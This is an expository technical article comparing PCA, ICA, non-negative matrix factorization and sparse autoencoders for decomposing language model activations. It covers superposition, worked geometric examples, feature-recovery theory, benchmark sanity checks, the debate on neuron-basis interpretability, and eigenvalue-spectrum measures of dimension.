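# PCA, ICA and non-negative matrix factorization versus sparse autoencoders for language model activations

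## The activation matrix and the four ways to factorize it

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words). It turns each token into a list of numbers, updates that list layer by layer, and uses the final version to predict the next token. The list at one token position and one place in the network is called an activation. Researchers study activations to learn what a model is computing, but the individual numbers are often hard to interpret. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a single neuron in a small model that responds to a mixture of academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Researchers therefore often look for directions, which are fixed patterns across all the numbers that add up in varying amounts to give each activation.

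Statisticians have long had methods for finding such directions, including principal component analysis (PCA), independent component analysis (ICA) and non-negative matrix factorization (NMF). Since 2023, most work on finding them in language models has used a small neural network called a sparse autoencoder (SAE). All four methods start from the same table of numbers and return the same kind of object, so we can write them in one notation and see exactly where they differ.

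### Where the table comes from

Current language models are mostly transformers. A transformer is a stack of layers, and each layer has an attention part, which moves information between token positions, and a feed-forward part (a multi-layer perceptron, or MLP), which works on each position separately. Neither part overwrites what came before. Each adds its output to a running vector, the residual stream. Leaving out normalization steps, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write a layer as

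stream after the layer = stream before it + attention output + MLP output

The residual stream is the most common place to collect activations. It is 512 numbers wide in Pythia-70M and 1,024 in Pythia-410M, the two small models that *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart et al., 2023) mainly studies. Activations can also be collected from the attention outputs or inside the MLP. In the MLP, one matrix expands the stream into a wider layer of neurons, a simple nonlinear function acts on each neuron (ReLU, for instance, replaces negative numbers with zero), and a second matrix maps the result back to the stream's width. The MLP activations are the neuron values before the second matrix, and are easy to confuse with the MLP outputs after it. Another option is the static token embeddings, which are the vectors the model starts with, one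 per vocabulary entry and the same in every context.

Whether a single coordinate is likely to mean something depends on where in the model the activations come from. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) uses word embeddings as an example. Multiplying them all by an invertible matrix, and undoing that multiplication in the weights that follow, changes the coordinates but not what the model computes. There is therefore no reason to expect any particular coordinate to mean anything. The same is true of the residual stream. In the MLP, the nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately, which makes the neuron axes special but doesn't guarantee that features line up with them.

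In *ICA Lens*, Liu and Han (2026) run a model over documents cut to at most 1,024 tokens, pick one million token positions at random and record the residual stream vector at each one. Each vector therefore reflects the text to its left. The vectors form the rows of a matrix X, which has n rows (tokens) and d columns (dimensions). For GPT-2 Small, X has a million rows and 768 columns. For static embeddings, X is the model's embedding table, which requires no text and has 50,257 rows for GPT-2.

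SAE training usually takes many more rows. Bricken and colleagues used 8 billion. For *Gemma Scope*, a public collection of SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models, Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) used 4 to 16 billion per SAE. Storing 8 billion rows from one site in one layer of the 9B model took about 100 tebibytes of disk. At that size, X is streamed in batches rather than held in memory all at once.

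Researchers also rescale X in different ways before they factorize it. Lieberum and colleagues leave out padding and the markers for the start and end of a text, then divide everything by one constant. Liu and Han scale each row to length 1, because a few token positions have enormous activations that distort the fit. Error figures from two papers may therefore describe different matrices, even for the same layer of the same model.

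### Code times dictionary

Every method here approximates X by a product:

X ≈ ZD

The dictionary D has k rows, each a direction in the d-dimensional activation space. The code Z has a row for each token and a column for each direction, and its entries are the coefficients. For a single activation x, x ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₖdₖ, usually plus a constant vector such as the average activation. Bricken and colleagues call their own SAE decomposition "just a linear matrix factorization". *A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation* (Fel, Boutin and colleagues, 2023) had already put PCA, NMF and SAEs into this form for image classifiers, where all three minimize the squared difference between X and ZD under different constraints.

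The constraints largely determine which directions a factorization finds. For any invertible k × k matrix M, replacing Z by ZM and D by M⁻¹D leaves the product ZD unchanged. The error stays the same, but the directions can change, so a good fit on its own is not enough to identify the right ones.

A dictionary is undercomplete if it has fewer directions than the activations have dimensions (k < d), complete if it has the same number, and overcomplete if it has more. Any complete set of linearly independent directions can reconstruct every activation exactly, even if the directions are chosen at random. If an overcomplete dictionary spans the space, each activation has infinitely many exact codes, so the method needs a rule for choosing one.

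| Method | Coefficients | Directions | How many | What selects the solution |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PCA | either sign | orthogonal | up to d | greatest variance |
| ICA | either sign | generally not orthogonal | up to d | least Gaussian projections |
| NMF | non-negative | non-negative | the user's choice | smallest squared error |
| Semi-NMF | non-negative | either sign | the user's choice | smallest squared error |
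| SAE | non-negative, mostly zero | either sign | usually well above d | squared error plus a limit on active latents |

**PCA** finds the direction in which the activations vary most, then the direction of greatest remaining variance at right angles to it, and so on. The code is the projection of the centred activation onto each direction. By the Eckart–Young–Mirsky theorem, no other k directions reconstruct the centred activations with a smaller squared error than the first k. But PCA chooses directions only by variance. As Fel and colleagues point out, a concept present in every example contributes nothing to the variance, so PCA may miss it. Because coefficients and directions can take either sign, the contributions of different components can also cancel. *Deep Feature Factorization For Concept Discovery* (2018) contrasts this with the purely additive sums of NMF.

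**ICA** first centres the data and whitens it, transforming it so that the coordinates are uncorrelated and the variance is 1 in every direction. Since variance no longer distinguishes directions, ICA uses the shape of the distribution instead, searching for the rotation of the whitened data whose coordinates are least Gaussian. Liu and Han tried this on language models because they expected a direction that tracks something specific to respond strongly to a small set of tokens, which should make it less Gaussian than a random direction.

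After the whitening is undone, each ICA component has two vectors. One is used to compute the component's coefficient from an activation, and the other, a row of D, is multiplied by that coefficient to give the component's contribution in activation space. The two vectors are the same in PCA but generally differ in ICA, so it is worth checking which one "the direction" refers to in a given paper.

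**NMF** allows only zero or positive numbers in both Z and D, so parts can add up but never cancel. On ResNet50, an image classifier, Fel and colleagues measured a relative error of 0.57 for NMF against 0.54 for PCA, while 44% of the NMF coefficients were zero and none of PCA's were. NMF also requires X to be non-negative. In language models, that holds for MLP activations after a ReLU, but not for the residual stream. Semi-NMF requires only the coefficients to be non-negative, so a component is either absent or present in some positive amount, and its direction can point anywhere. *Archetypal SAE* (Fel, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) used it instead of NMF on vision models for this reason, and Barez and colleagues report that most of the factorization work on network activations has done the same.

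### The superposition hypothesis

The usual reason for using more directions than dimensions is the superposition hypothesis, which Elhage and colleagues set out in full. It holds that a network represents more features (properties of its input) than it has dimensions. Only d directions can be mutually orthogonal in d dimensions, so the features' directions are only almost orthogonal, and whenever one feature is active the others appear to be slightly active too. This interference is tolerable if each feature is rare, because then few are active at once and a nonlinear function can filter out the small false signals.

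Elhage and colleagues showed the effect in a toy network that compressed 20 synthetic features into 5 numbers and then reconstructed them. A linear version kept the five most important features, much as PCA would. With a ReLU at the output, the network stored more than five when the features were rare enough, at first by placing two of them in opposite directions along one line.

That demonstration used a toy model. Barez and colleagues stress that superposition is still a hypothesis for large language models. It would produce neurons that respond to several unrelated things, but such neurons can also arise in networks that have room for every feature. If the hypothesis holds, no dictionary of d or fewer directions can give each feature its own axis.

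### The sparse autoencoder

An SAE is a network with one hidden layer, and its usual design follows from the hypothesis: many directions, few in use at a time. With x as a row vector,

z = ReLU((x − b)E + c)

x̂ = zD + b

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The encoder E is a d × k matrix that computes the code z from the activation. The decoder D is the dictionary, and it turns the code into a reconstruction x̂. Training adjusts E, D and the two offset vectors b and c to reduce the average loss. The loss is the squared error plus an L1 penalty weighted by the constant λ. The penalty is simply the sum of the coefficients, because ReLU has already made them non-negative. Bricken and colleagues applied this method to an MLP layer of 512 neurons, with dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 directions, and mostly analyzed one with 4,096.

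Each hidden unit in an SAE, with its encoder and decoder directions, is called a latent. Lieberum and colleagues prefer that word to "feature" because what an SAE has learned may differ from what the model represents.

The L1 penalty stands in for a penalty on the number of non-zero coefficients. That number changes in jumps, so its derivative is zero almost everywhere and provides no signal for gradient descent. Penalizing the sum of the coefficients works, but has two side effects. Training could lower the penalty by making all the coefficients small and the decoder directions long, so implementations usually fix the directions at length 1. The penalty also pulls every coefficient towards zero, including those of latents that are clearly active. Two later designs avoid this shrinkage. The TopK SAE, from *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024),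 keeps the largest coefficients up to a fixed number, sets the rest to zero and needs no penalty. The JumpReLU SAE, from *Jumping Ahead* (2024), sets a coefficient to zero unless it exceeds a threshold learned separately for each latent, and penalizes the number of active latents directly.

An SAE differs from older sparse dictionary methods in its encoder. The older methods run a separate search for the best code for each activation, while an SAE computes the code in one step, which takes far less compute over billions of tokens. Bricken and colleagues had another reason for preferring the weaker encoder: an elaborate search might recover features that the model's own simple layers cannot extract.

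### Measuring sparsity and error

Two numbers describe most of these fits. L0 is the average number of non-zero coefficients per activation. For PCA and ICA on real data it is simply k, since a projection is practically never exactly zero. The fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) is the squared reconstruction error divided by the error from always predicting the average activation:

FVU = Σ‖xᵢ − x̂ᵢ‖² / Σ‖xᵢ − x̄‖²

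A perfect reconstruction scores 0, and a method that does no better than the average scores 1.

Suppose there are four activations in two dimensions: (3, 0), (−3, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1). Their mean is (0, 0), so the denominator of the FVU is 9 + 9 + 1 + 1 = 20. PCA with one component picks the horizontal axis. It reconstructs the first two points exactly and the other two as (0, 0), for an error of 1 + 1 = 2 and an FVU of 0.1. The FVU is low even though half of the points are reconstructed as zero, because those points are close to the mean. A dictionary of four directions (right, left, up, down) with non-negative coefficients is overcomplete and reconstructs each point exactly with one direction, so its FVU is 0 and its L0 is 1. It gives (3, 0) and (−3, 0) separate directions, while PCA represents them as positive and negative multiples of the same direction. Whether separate directions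 are better depends on whether the two points really are opposites, which FVU does not measure.

### Reconstruction, interpretability and steering

A low FVU doesn't guarantee that the model still works on the rebuilt activations. The direct check is to replace x with x̂ while the model runs and measure how much worse its predictions get. Lieberum and colleagues found that FVU was roughly comparable across sites in Gemma 2, but predictions consistently suffered more in the residual stream. When Gao and colleagues put the reconstructions of a 16-million-latent SAE into GPT-4, its predictions fell to the level of a model trained with about 10% of GPT-4's compute. On a more lenient scale, where deleting the activation counts as zero, the same SAE scored 98.2%.

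Interpretability is a separate test of whether someone can state what a direction responds to. Cunningham and colleagues used an automated procedure that Bills and colleagues introduced in 2023. A language model reads passages on which the direction is active, writes a description, and then uses the description to predict the direction's activity on other text. The score is the correlation between predicted and actual activity. Good reconstruction doesn't imply a good score. Gao and colleagues give the extreme case of an infinitely wide SAE with one active latent per token, which could reconstruct every possible activation perfectly by assigning each its own latent, but would reveal no structure.

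Steering tests a direction by adding a multiple of it to the activations while the model runs and checking whether the output changes as intended. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) compared interpretability and steering scores across a pool of SAEs and found a Kendall rank correlation of about 0.30. Ignoring ties, this means the more interpretable SAE also steered better in about 65% of pairs, compared with 50% by chance. The correlation was strongest for very sparse SAEs, and it weakened and sometimes reversed as more latents were active.

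*SAEBench* (2025), a widely used set of tests, scores SAEs on four capabilities because a single metric can hide trade-offs. None of its scores compares a dictionary with the features the model really has, because nobody has a list of those. To check whether such tests rank SAEs correctly, *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) therefore used a synthetic model whose activations were built from about 16,000 known directions.

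## Why a basis with no more directions than dimensions cannot separate superposed features

If a model stores more features than it has dimensions, PCA and ICA cannot give each feature its own direction. An example with three features in two dimensions shows what the methods return instead.

### Three features in a plane

Take three unit vectors 120 degrees apart:

f₁ = (1, 0), f₂ = (−0.5, 0.87), f₃ = (−0.5, −0.87)

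Each activation equals f₁, f₂ or f₃ with probability p each, and zero otherwise, so no two features are ever active together. The three vectors sum to zero, so the mean activation is also zero.

Along a direction at angle θ to f₁, the variance that PCA maximizes is

p[cos²θ + cos²(θ − 120°) + cos²(θ + 120°)] = 1.5p

because the three squared cosines add up to 1.5 whatever θ is. The covariance matrix is therefore 1.5p times the identity, and PCA has no preferred axis. Software will still return two axes, but sampling noise alone determines them, and a fresh sample would give a different pair.

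ICA starts by whitening, which here just rescales the plane, since the variance is already equal in all directions. It then needs a measure of how far a projection is from Gaussian. A common one is kurtosis, the average fourth power of the centred projection divided by its squared variance. It is 3 for a Gaussian, and excess kurtosis is what remains after subtracting that 3. The fourth powers of the three cosines add up to 9/8 at every angle, so the kurtosis is

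(9p/8) / (1.5p)² = 0.5/p

in every direction. If each feature is active on 1% of tokens, that comes to 50, which is very far from Gaussian, but it is equally far at every angle. Kurtosis-based ICA has nothing to choose between. Letting the three features switch on independently changes the numbers slightly, but they remain the same in every direction.

Other measures do prefer some angles. Skewness, which uses third powers, peaks at f₁, f₂ and f₃, so a search for the most skewed direction would find a real feature, say f₁. But ICA's axes must be perpendicular after whitening, so the second axis has to be (0, 1). On that axis f₂ has the coefficient 0.87 and f₃ has −0.87. Someone who labelled the component from its strongest positive examples would describe f₂ and miss f₃. Changing the measure cannot fix this, because no two of the features are perpendicular, so a pair of perpendicular axes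 can match at most one of them.

Allowing basis directions that aren't orthogonal helps only a little. A basis made of f₁ and f₂ matches two features exactly, but f₃ = −f₁ − f₂, so the third feature has a coordinate of −1 along both directions.

### What a third direction adds

An SAE with three latents can use f₁, f₂ and f₃ as both encoder and decoder directions, with no offsets. When f₁ is active alone, its dot products with the three encoder directions are 1, −0.5 and −0.5. The ReLU sets the two negative values to zero, and the decoder reconstructs f₁ exactly. The same happens when f₂ or f₃ is active alone. Elhage and colleagues' toy networks relied on the same kind of filtering.

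The table compares this SAE with the two perpendicular axes, and adds cases where several features are active at once.

| Activation | Axis (1, 0) | Axis (0, 1) | Latent 1 | Latent 2 | Latent 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| f₁ | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| f₂ | −0.5 | 0.87 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| f₃ | −0.5 | −0.87 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| f₁ + f₂ | 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| f₂ + f₃ | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
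| f₁ + f₂ + f₃ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When two features are active together, the latents return half of each feature's true value. Different encoder weights can't fix this. For latent 1 to return 1 on f₁, on f₁ + f₂ and on f₁ + f₃, its encoder direction would have to be perpendicular to both f₂ and f₃, and in a plane only the zero vector is. The error comes from computing the code in one step, since the activation still contains enough information to recover the correct code. Of all the non-negative codes that reproduce f₁ + f₂, (1, 1, 0) has the smallest sum, so the slower search used by older sparse dictionary methods would find it.

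How much the error matters depends on how rare the features are. If they are independent and each is active 1% of the time, exactly two are active at the same time about a hundredth as often as exactly one is. If all three are active, they cancel, and no method can distinguish the resulting activation from one with no active features.

Semi-NMF could also use f₁, f₂ and f₃ here because, unlike PCA and ICA, it can have more components than there are dimensions. However, requiring non-negative coefficients isn't always enough to determine the directions.

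### The general argument

PCA and ICA return at most d components for activations in d dimensions, because no more than d directions can be linearly independent. If the activations contain m > d features, at least m − d of them have no component of their own. The directions of these features still lie in the same space, so they appear as mixtures of components that match other features or no feature at all.

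PCA has two further limitations. It can match a group of features only if their directions are mutually perpendicular, and when two eigenvalues of the covariance matrix are equal, every rotation of the corresponding pair of axes fits equally well. This was the case in the two-dimensional example, where both eigenvalues were equal.

ICA's restriction is milder because it requires perpendicular axes only after whitening. If there are at most d independent features, whitening makes their directions perpendicular, so the requirement does not rule out the correct axes. If there are more than d, whitening cannot make all their directions perpendicular, because a d-dimensional space has at most d mutually perpendicular directions.

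Two dimensions exaggerate the problem, however. The Welch bound, which *Superposition Without Interference?* (Miller, Draye and Schölkopf, 2026) uses to analyze SAE dictionaries, limits how far apart directions can be. For any set of unit vectors in d dimensions, the average squared dot product over all pairs, including each vector with itself, is at least 1/d. The three vectors in the plane have an average of exactly 0.5, so they are as spread out as three directions can be. For 24,576 directions in GPT-2 Small's 768 dimensions, the bound only requires a root-mean-square dot product of about 0.036 between different directions, or an angle of roughly 88 degrees.

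In such a space, an orthogonal basis can come close to many features at once. According to random matrix theory, the closest orthogonal basis to 768 random directions in 768 dimensions has an average cosine of about 0.85 with them. PCA or ICA may not find that basis, but the orthogonality requirement doesn't prevent them from finding it. Any features beyond those 768 still have no axis.

### Detecting one feature is easier than separating them all

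The first axis in the table detects f₁ quite well. Its coefficient is 1 when f₁ is active alone, 0.5 when one other feature is also active, and zero or negative in every other case. A threshold at 0.25 therefore detects f₁ except when all three features are active, even though the second axis is a mixture. An undercomplete basis can be useful partly because a component close to an important feature can detect it, whatever the rest of the basis contains.

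A linear readout takes the dot product of the activation with a vector b. If the active features have strengths zⱼ and directions aⱼ, the result is Σ zⱼ(b · aⱼ), which is the wanted feature's term plus interference from the others. Elhage and colleagues argued that storing a feature linearly makes it linearly accessible, because a neuron in the next layer can select it in a single step. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) shows that linear accessibility is a stronger condition than linear storage. If at most s of m possible features are active at once and any decoding procedure is allowed, a number of dimensions proportional to s log(m/s) is enough to recover every feature. If a linear readout has to recover every feature to within a fixed error, the number needed lies between constant multiples of (s²/log s) log(m/s) and s² log m.

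Doubling the number of active features therefore roughly doubles the dimensions needed in the first case and nearly quadruples them in the second. In both cases, the dimensions needed grow only logarithmically with the total number of features, so both kinds of decoding allow far more features than dimensions. Garg and colleagues also show that giving each readout an offset and an activation function, as an SAE encoder does, doesn't greatly increase how many features fit.

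The proof also distinguishes a feature's direction in the activation from the vector used to read the feature. The reading vector must be nearly perpendicular to the other features' directions, but those directions may overlap heavily with one another. Two SAE latents with similar decoder directions may therefore still detect different features.

### When a sparse dictionary recovers the features

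An overcomplete dictionary has room for every feature, but many different dictionaries can fit the same activations. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, prove conditions under which the true one stands out:

- Every activation is an exact sum of at most K features, with non-negative strengths.
- No combination of up to 2K feature directions comes close to cancelling out. Low coherence, meaning little overlap between directions, helps to ensure this.
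- The data are rich enough. Every combination of K features occurs, at sufficiently varied strengths.

Under these conditions, no other dictionary of the same kind can fit all the activations exactly with fewer than K features each. A dictionary with fewer directions must use at least 2K features for some activations. In the plane, K is 1 when one feature is active at a time, and the basis of f₁ and f₂ has one fewer direction but needs two coefficients to represent f₃. With K = 2, the second condition fails because f₁ + f₂ + f₃ = 0.

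The third condition matters because if two features always occur together in the training text, no method can use the activations to tell them apart.

Peng and colleagues also prove an approximate version for dictionaries that are too small. If training gets close to the lowest possible error with a suitable number of active latents, the dictionary recovers the most common features in the data, and a larger dictionary adds rarer ones. They tested this by training SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector. In SAEs with roughly 4,000 latents, about 70% of the latents had a match in every larger SAE. SAEs trained on different text collections shared 26% to 59% of their latents, while the overlap for PCA was mostly zero and at most 15%.

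That is strong evidence that sparsity produces directions that depend less on the choice of text, but weaker evidence that these are the features the model uses, because two SAEs could both learn something in the text that the model never uses.

### An SAE can reconstruct well and still miss the features

With artificial data, where the true features are known, SAEs often do much worse than the theory allows. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (February 2026) built activations from 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, with 20 active on average. They trained four kinds of SAE, each with exactly 3,200 latents and a target L0 of 20 to match the data. These were TopK, JumpReLU, BatchTopK (which limits the number of active latents across a batch instead of per activation) and Matryoshka (which trains nested dictionaries of increasing size).

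In the more realistic version, some features were thousands of times more common than others. All four SAEs explained about 71% of the variance (an FVU of 0.29). JumpReLU, BatchTopK and Matryoshka recovered only 7% to 9% of the true features, and TopK recovered 43%. Nearly all the recovered features were among the most frequent. This resembles the order that Peng and colleagues predict, but dictionary size can't be the cause because the SAEs had enough latents for every feature.

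The gap between designs widened sharply when all features were equally common. TopK recovered 99.9% of the 3,200 features, while BatchTopK recovered only 3, though it still explained about 67% of the variance. A feature counted as recovered if some latent had a cosine above 0.8 with it. TopK's result shows that the data contained enough information, so BatchTopK's failure came from its design and training. The test is hard, however, because random directions in 100 dimensions typically overlap by about 0.1, and with 20 features active the interference on a single readout is roughly half as large as the signal.

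Nobody can count how many features an SAE recovers from a real model, so Korznikov and colleagues asked whether the usual tests could distinguish a trained SAE from a partly random one. Most of their experiments used layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. In the baseline that came closest to the normal SAE, each decoder direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random initial direction. At an L0 of 160, the JumpReLU version of this baseline explained 79% of the variance, compared with 85% for the normal SAE. The BatchTopK version scored 0.88 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for the normal SAE.

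That constraint still left the baseline a lot of room to learn. A direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting point can have a cosine of 0.6 with any chosen direction perpendicular to that starting point, while the cosine between two random directions in that model's 2,304-dimensional residual stream typically has a magnitude of only 0.02.

Keeping the random decoder directions completely fixed is a cleaner test, and the results are mixed. Explained variance fell to 58%. The BatchTopK score for editing one fact about a subject without changing its other facts fell from 0.72–0.74 to 0.57–0.62. But when predicting a concept such as sentiment from the single best latent, the fixed directions scored 0.70 at an L0 of 225, the same as the trained ones. With 73,728 latents, some will track a concept by chance. A good probing score is therefore poor evidence that an SAE has separated the model's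 features, whereas reconstruction and editing scores are at least higher when the directions are learned.

### Whether MLP neurons are superposed at all

The argument assumes there are more features than dimensions. In late 2026, several researchers disputed this assumption for MLP activations, which have a built-in basis, the neurons, with exactly one direction per dimension. If each neuron represented only one feature, this basis would already separate the features, and an SAE would be unnecessary there.

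Cammarata's October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, from the interpretability company Goodfire, argues that this is close to the truth. Cammarata estimates from preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B that about 90% of "neuron poles" (a neuron's positive and negative activations, taken separately) have one main function, and another 7% have two related ones. In 2023, the median neuron in Bricken and colleagues' small model scored 0 out of 14 for interpretability. Cammarata attributes the difference to better tools and more modern models, and explains many of the remaining oddities as neurons expanding to detect related things. For example, one neuron that detected "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy".

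Cammarata acknowledges that the 90% figure depends on what counts as one job and on how weak an activation must be before the auditor ignores it. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) are more cautious in Goodfire's companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, and accept that some neurons do have unrelated jobs. They studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few of its many MLP blocks. Setting the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in the chosen blocks to zero raised the model's loss by only 2.9%.

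*LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, a pseudonymous reply by inneratom-ai (2026), tested how far that sparsity extends by measuring 23 models under the same 2.9% limit. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but many more in total. Between the smallest and largest Gemma 3 models, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, while the number needed per token rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. Even if each neuron were readable, a prediction that depends on hundreds of thousands of them would not be easy to read. Tracing the causes of a particular behavior may require far fewer neurons. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, report that MLP neurons are as sparse a feature basis as SAEs, and use them to trace such causes.

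*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, Anthropic, 2026) examines what neurons do to the output as well as what activates them. It describes a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that responds both to the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and to questions about the author of a Gospel. In both cases, the neuron promotes the word "John". Across the sampled cases, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. Sorting neurons only by the text that activates them would therefore make superposition look more common than it is.

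### The residual stream has no such basis

Even if each neuron represented only one feature, the residual stream would still be crowded. A neuron adds its activation times one fixed vector to the stream, so *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) treats the neuron as a steering vector that the context switches on. GPT-2 Small has 12 layers of 3,072 neurons, so 36,864 such vectors share 768 dimensions. They cannot all be perpendicular, though many may carry similar content.

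Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) make the same point about features in general in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*. Even if researchers found a perfect set of features, the model would still write and read them through a residual stream with fewer dimensions than features. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects something like superposition in the residual stream of a network near full capacity but not in its MLP neurons, because compression is needed more in the stream and superposition everywhere would create too much interference. So the counting argument is strongest for the residual stream, which is also where researchers most often fit these methods.

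It is less clear how close to perpendicular the features in the residual stream are. Miller and colleagues adjusted a 65,536-latent SAE on Gemma 2 2B, with and without a penalty on overlap between decoder directions, and then fine-tuned the model around it. Overlap was highest without the penalty, so the latents did not become nearly orthogonal on their own. With the penalty, the model solved grade-school math problems about as well as before, and swapping one latent for another disturbed its reasoning less. In one case, they replaced the latent for "Mike" with one for the prefix "aqua", and the model solved the same problem about Aquaman. Because they had fine-tuned the model to fit the SAE, these results give little evidence about how an ordinary model arranges its features.

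A more basic objection is that features may not be directions at all. Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, trained a single steering vector that produced four different behaviors when added at four different strengths. In another experiment, two vectors each steered the model towards a different task, but their sum steered it towards a third, unrelated task. Hewitt optimized these vectors for these effects, so they may not resemble anything the model produces while reading text. But they show that lengthening a vector doesn't always strengthen the same feature, and adding two vectors doesn't always combine their features. PCA, ICA, semi-NMF and SAEs all reconstruct activations by scaling directions and adding them up, so a larger dictionary won't help where features don't scale and add in this way.

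## Measuring the eigenvalue spectrum and intrinsic dimension before choosing a method

Activations vary far more in some directions than in others, and a direction in which they hardly vary adds little room. The counting argument ignores this difference when it treats the width of an activation vector, d, as the number of dimensions a model has to work with. One pass over the data is enough to measure how the variance is spread. This spread determines how well PCA will reconstruct the activations and can help predict problems in training an SAE, but it does not show how many features there are.

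### Reducing a spectrum to one number

The first step is to subtract the average activation from every row of X. The covariance matrix is the transpose of this centred matrix times the matrix itself, divided by n − 1. It is a d × d table of how each pair of coordinates varies together. Its eigenvectors are the PCA directions, and its eigenvalues are the variances along them. The spectrum is the list of eigenvalues λ₁, λ₂ and so on, sorted from largest to smallest.

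A program that streams X in batches only has to keep a running d × d total, which is about 17 million numbers when d is 4,096. The sample still needs many more than d tokens. With n tokens, at most n − 1 eigenvalues can be above zero, however many dimensions the model uses.

Some papers use the singular values σ of the centred matrix instead of the eigenvalues. Each singular value is the square root of the corresponding eigenvalue, times a shared constant. The two lists hold the same information, but the same summary computed from each will give different results, because squaring exaggerates the difference between large and small values.

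The effective rank is the exponential of the entropy −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ, where pᵢ is each singular value's share of the total. It equals k when k singular values are equal and the rest are zero, so it works as a soft count of the dimensions in use. For singular values 4, 2, 1 and 1, the shares are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8, the entropy is 1.21, and the effective rank is 3.36. The same formula applied to the eigenvalues, which are proportional to 16, 4, 1 and 1, gives 2.28. The participation ratio, (Σλ)²/Σλ², also equals k when k eigenvalues are equal and the rest are zero, but it depends mostly on the largest ones. In this example it is 22²/274, or 1.77.

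The disagreement gets much worse with more dimensions. If the kth eigenvalue of a 768-dimensional space is proportional to 1/k, the first component holds about 14% of the variance and the first 77 hold about 68%.

| Measure | Singular values 4, 2, 1, 1 | Eigenvalues proportional to 1/k, d = 768 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Effective rank from singular values | 3.36 | 608 (79% of d) |
| Effective rank from eigenvalues | 2.28 | 152 (20%) |
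| Participation ratio | 1.77 | 32 (4%) |

A paper could correctly report that a given set of language model activations uses most of its dimensions or hardly any, depending on the formula used to measure dimension. Published figures are therefore comparable only if they use the same formula.

### Power-law fits for feed-forward layers

Another way to summarize a spectrum is to fit a power law, in which the k-th eigenvalue λ is proportional to k^−α. On a plot of log λ against log k, this is a straight line with slope −α. A larger α means the leading components hold more of the variance, and α = 1 gives the 1/k example above.

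*Spectral Scaling Laws in Language Models* (Jha and Reagen, 2025) reports power-law exponents (α) of about 1.1 to 1.3 for the eigenvalue spectra of MLP activations in LLaMA-style models. With 3,072 neurons and α = 1.2, the first component would hold 22% of the variance, and the first tenth of the components would together hold 87%.

Jha and Reagen trained models of 70, 130 and 250 million parameters from scratch, with MLP layers between one and eight times as wide as the residual stream, and computed the effective rank and participation ratio from the eigenvalues. In the 130-million-parameter model with 3,072 neurons per layer, the effective rank was 582 and the participation ratio was 25. Doubling the width roughly doubled the effective rank, but increased the participation ratio by only a third to a half. They conclude that extra neurons mostly add directions with little variance.

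However, the estimate of the participation ratio's slow growth is imprecise. For two of the three model sizes, the confidence interval on the growth rate includes zero. The experiments also stop at 250 million parameters, far below the size of the models in most current SAE work.

### Attention outputs occupy fewer dimensions

How evenly the variance is spread also depends on where in the model the activations come from. *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs* (Wang, Ge et al., 2026) computed the effective rank from the singular values of 10 million activations at each of several sites, leaving out the rare activations with extreme norms. Across several model families, the effective rank was around 60% of the dimensions for attention outputs and around 90% for MLP outputs and the residual stream.

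Sampling error is negligible here. Five separate samples from the middle layer of Llama-3.1-8B had an average effective rank of 2,523 out of 4,096, with a standard deviation of 0.4. The choice of formula affects the result far more. If a 4,096-dimensional spectrum followed a power law and had an effective rank of 90% of its dimensions by this measure, its effective rank computed from eigenvalues would be a little under half the dimensions, and its participation ratio would be about a tenth of them.

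Wang and colleagues therefore ran a test that doesn't depend on these formulas. They kept only the leading components of the activations at one site and measured the model's prediction loss. They scored this loss on a scale where deleting the activations counts as 0% and the intact model counts as 100%. Recovering 99% of the loss took 39.1% of the dimensions for attention outputs, 95.3% for MLP outputs, and 96.9% for the residual stream.

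The true contrast is probably larger than the measured one. Deleting the whole residual stream does much more damage than deleting one layer's attention output, so the last 1% is a larger loss of performance in the residual stream. The residual stream needed nearly every dimension even under this more lenient standard.

Much of the compression in attention outputs comes from the output matrix, which the layer applies after joining the outputs of its parallel heads end to end. Wang and colleagues separated the variance of the joined head outputs from how much the matrix stretches or shrinks each direction, and found that the matrix causes most of the decline at the low end of the spectrum. It therefore matters whether attention activations are collected before or after the matrix. Lieberum and colleagues trained Gemma Scope's attention SAEs on the joined head outputs, before the matrix is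 applied.

The 60% and 90% figures also vary with the kind of text. The residual stream of Qwen3-8B had an effective rank of 3,140 out of 4,096 on Chinese text but 2,000 on computer code, where the model's attention outputs had a higher rank of 2,410. The spectrum therefore has to be measured on the same model, layer and kind of text that the decomposition is meant for.

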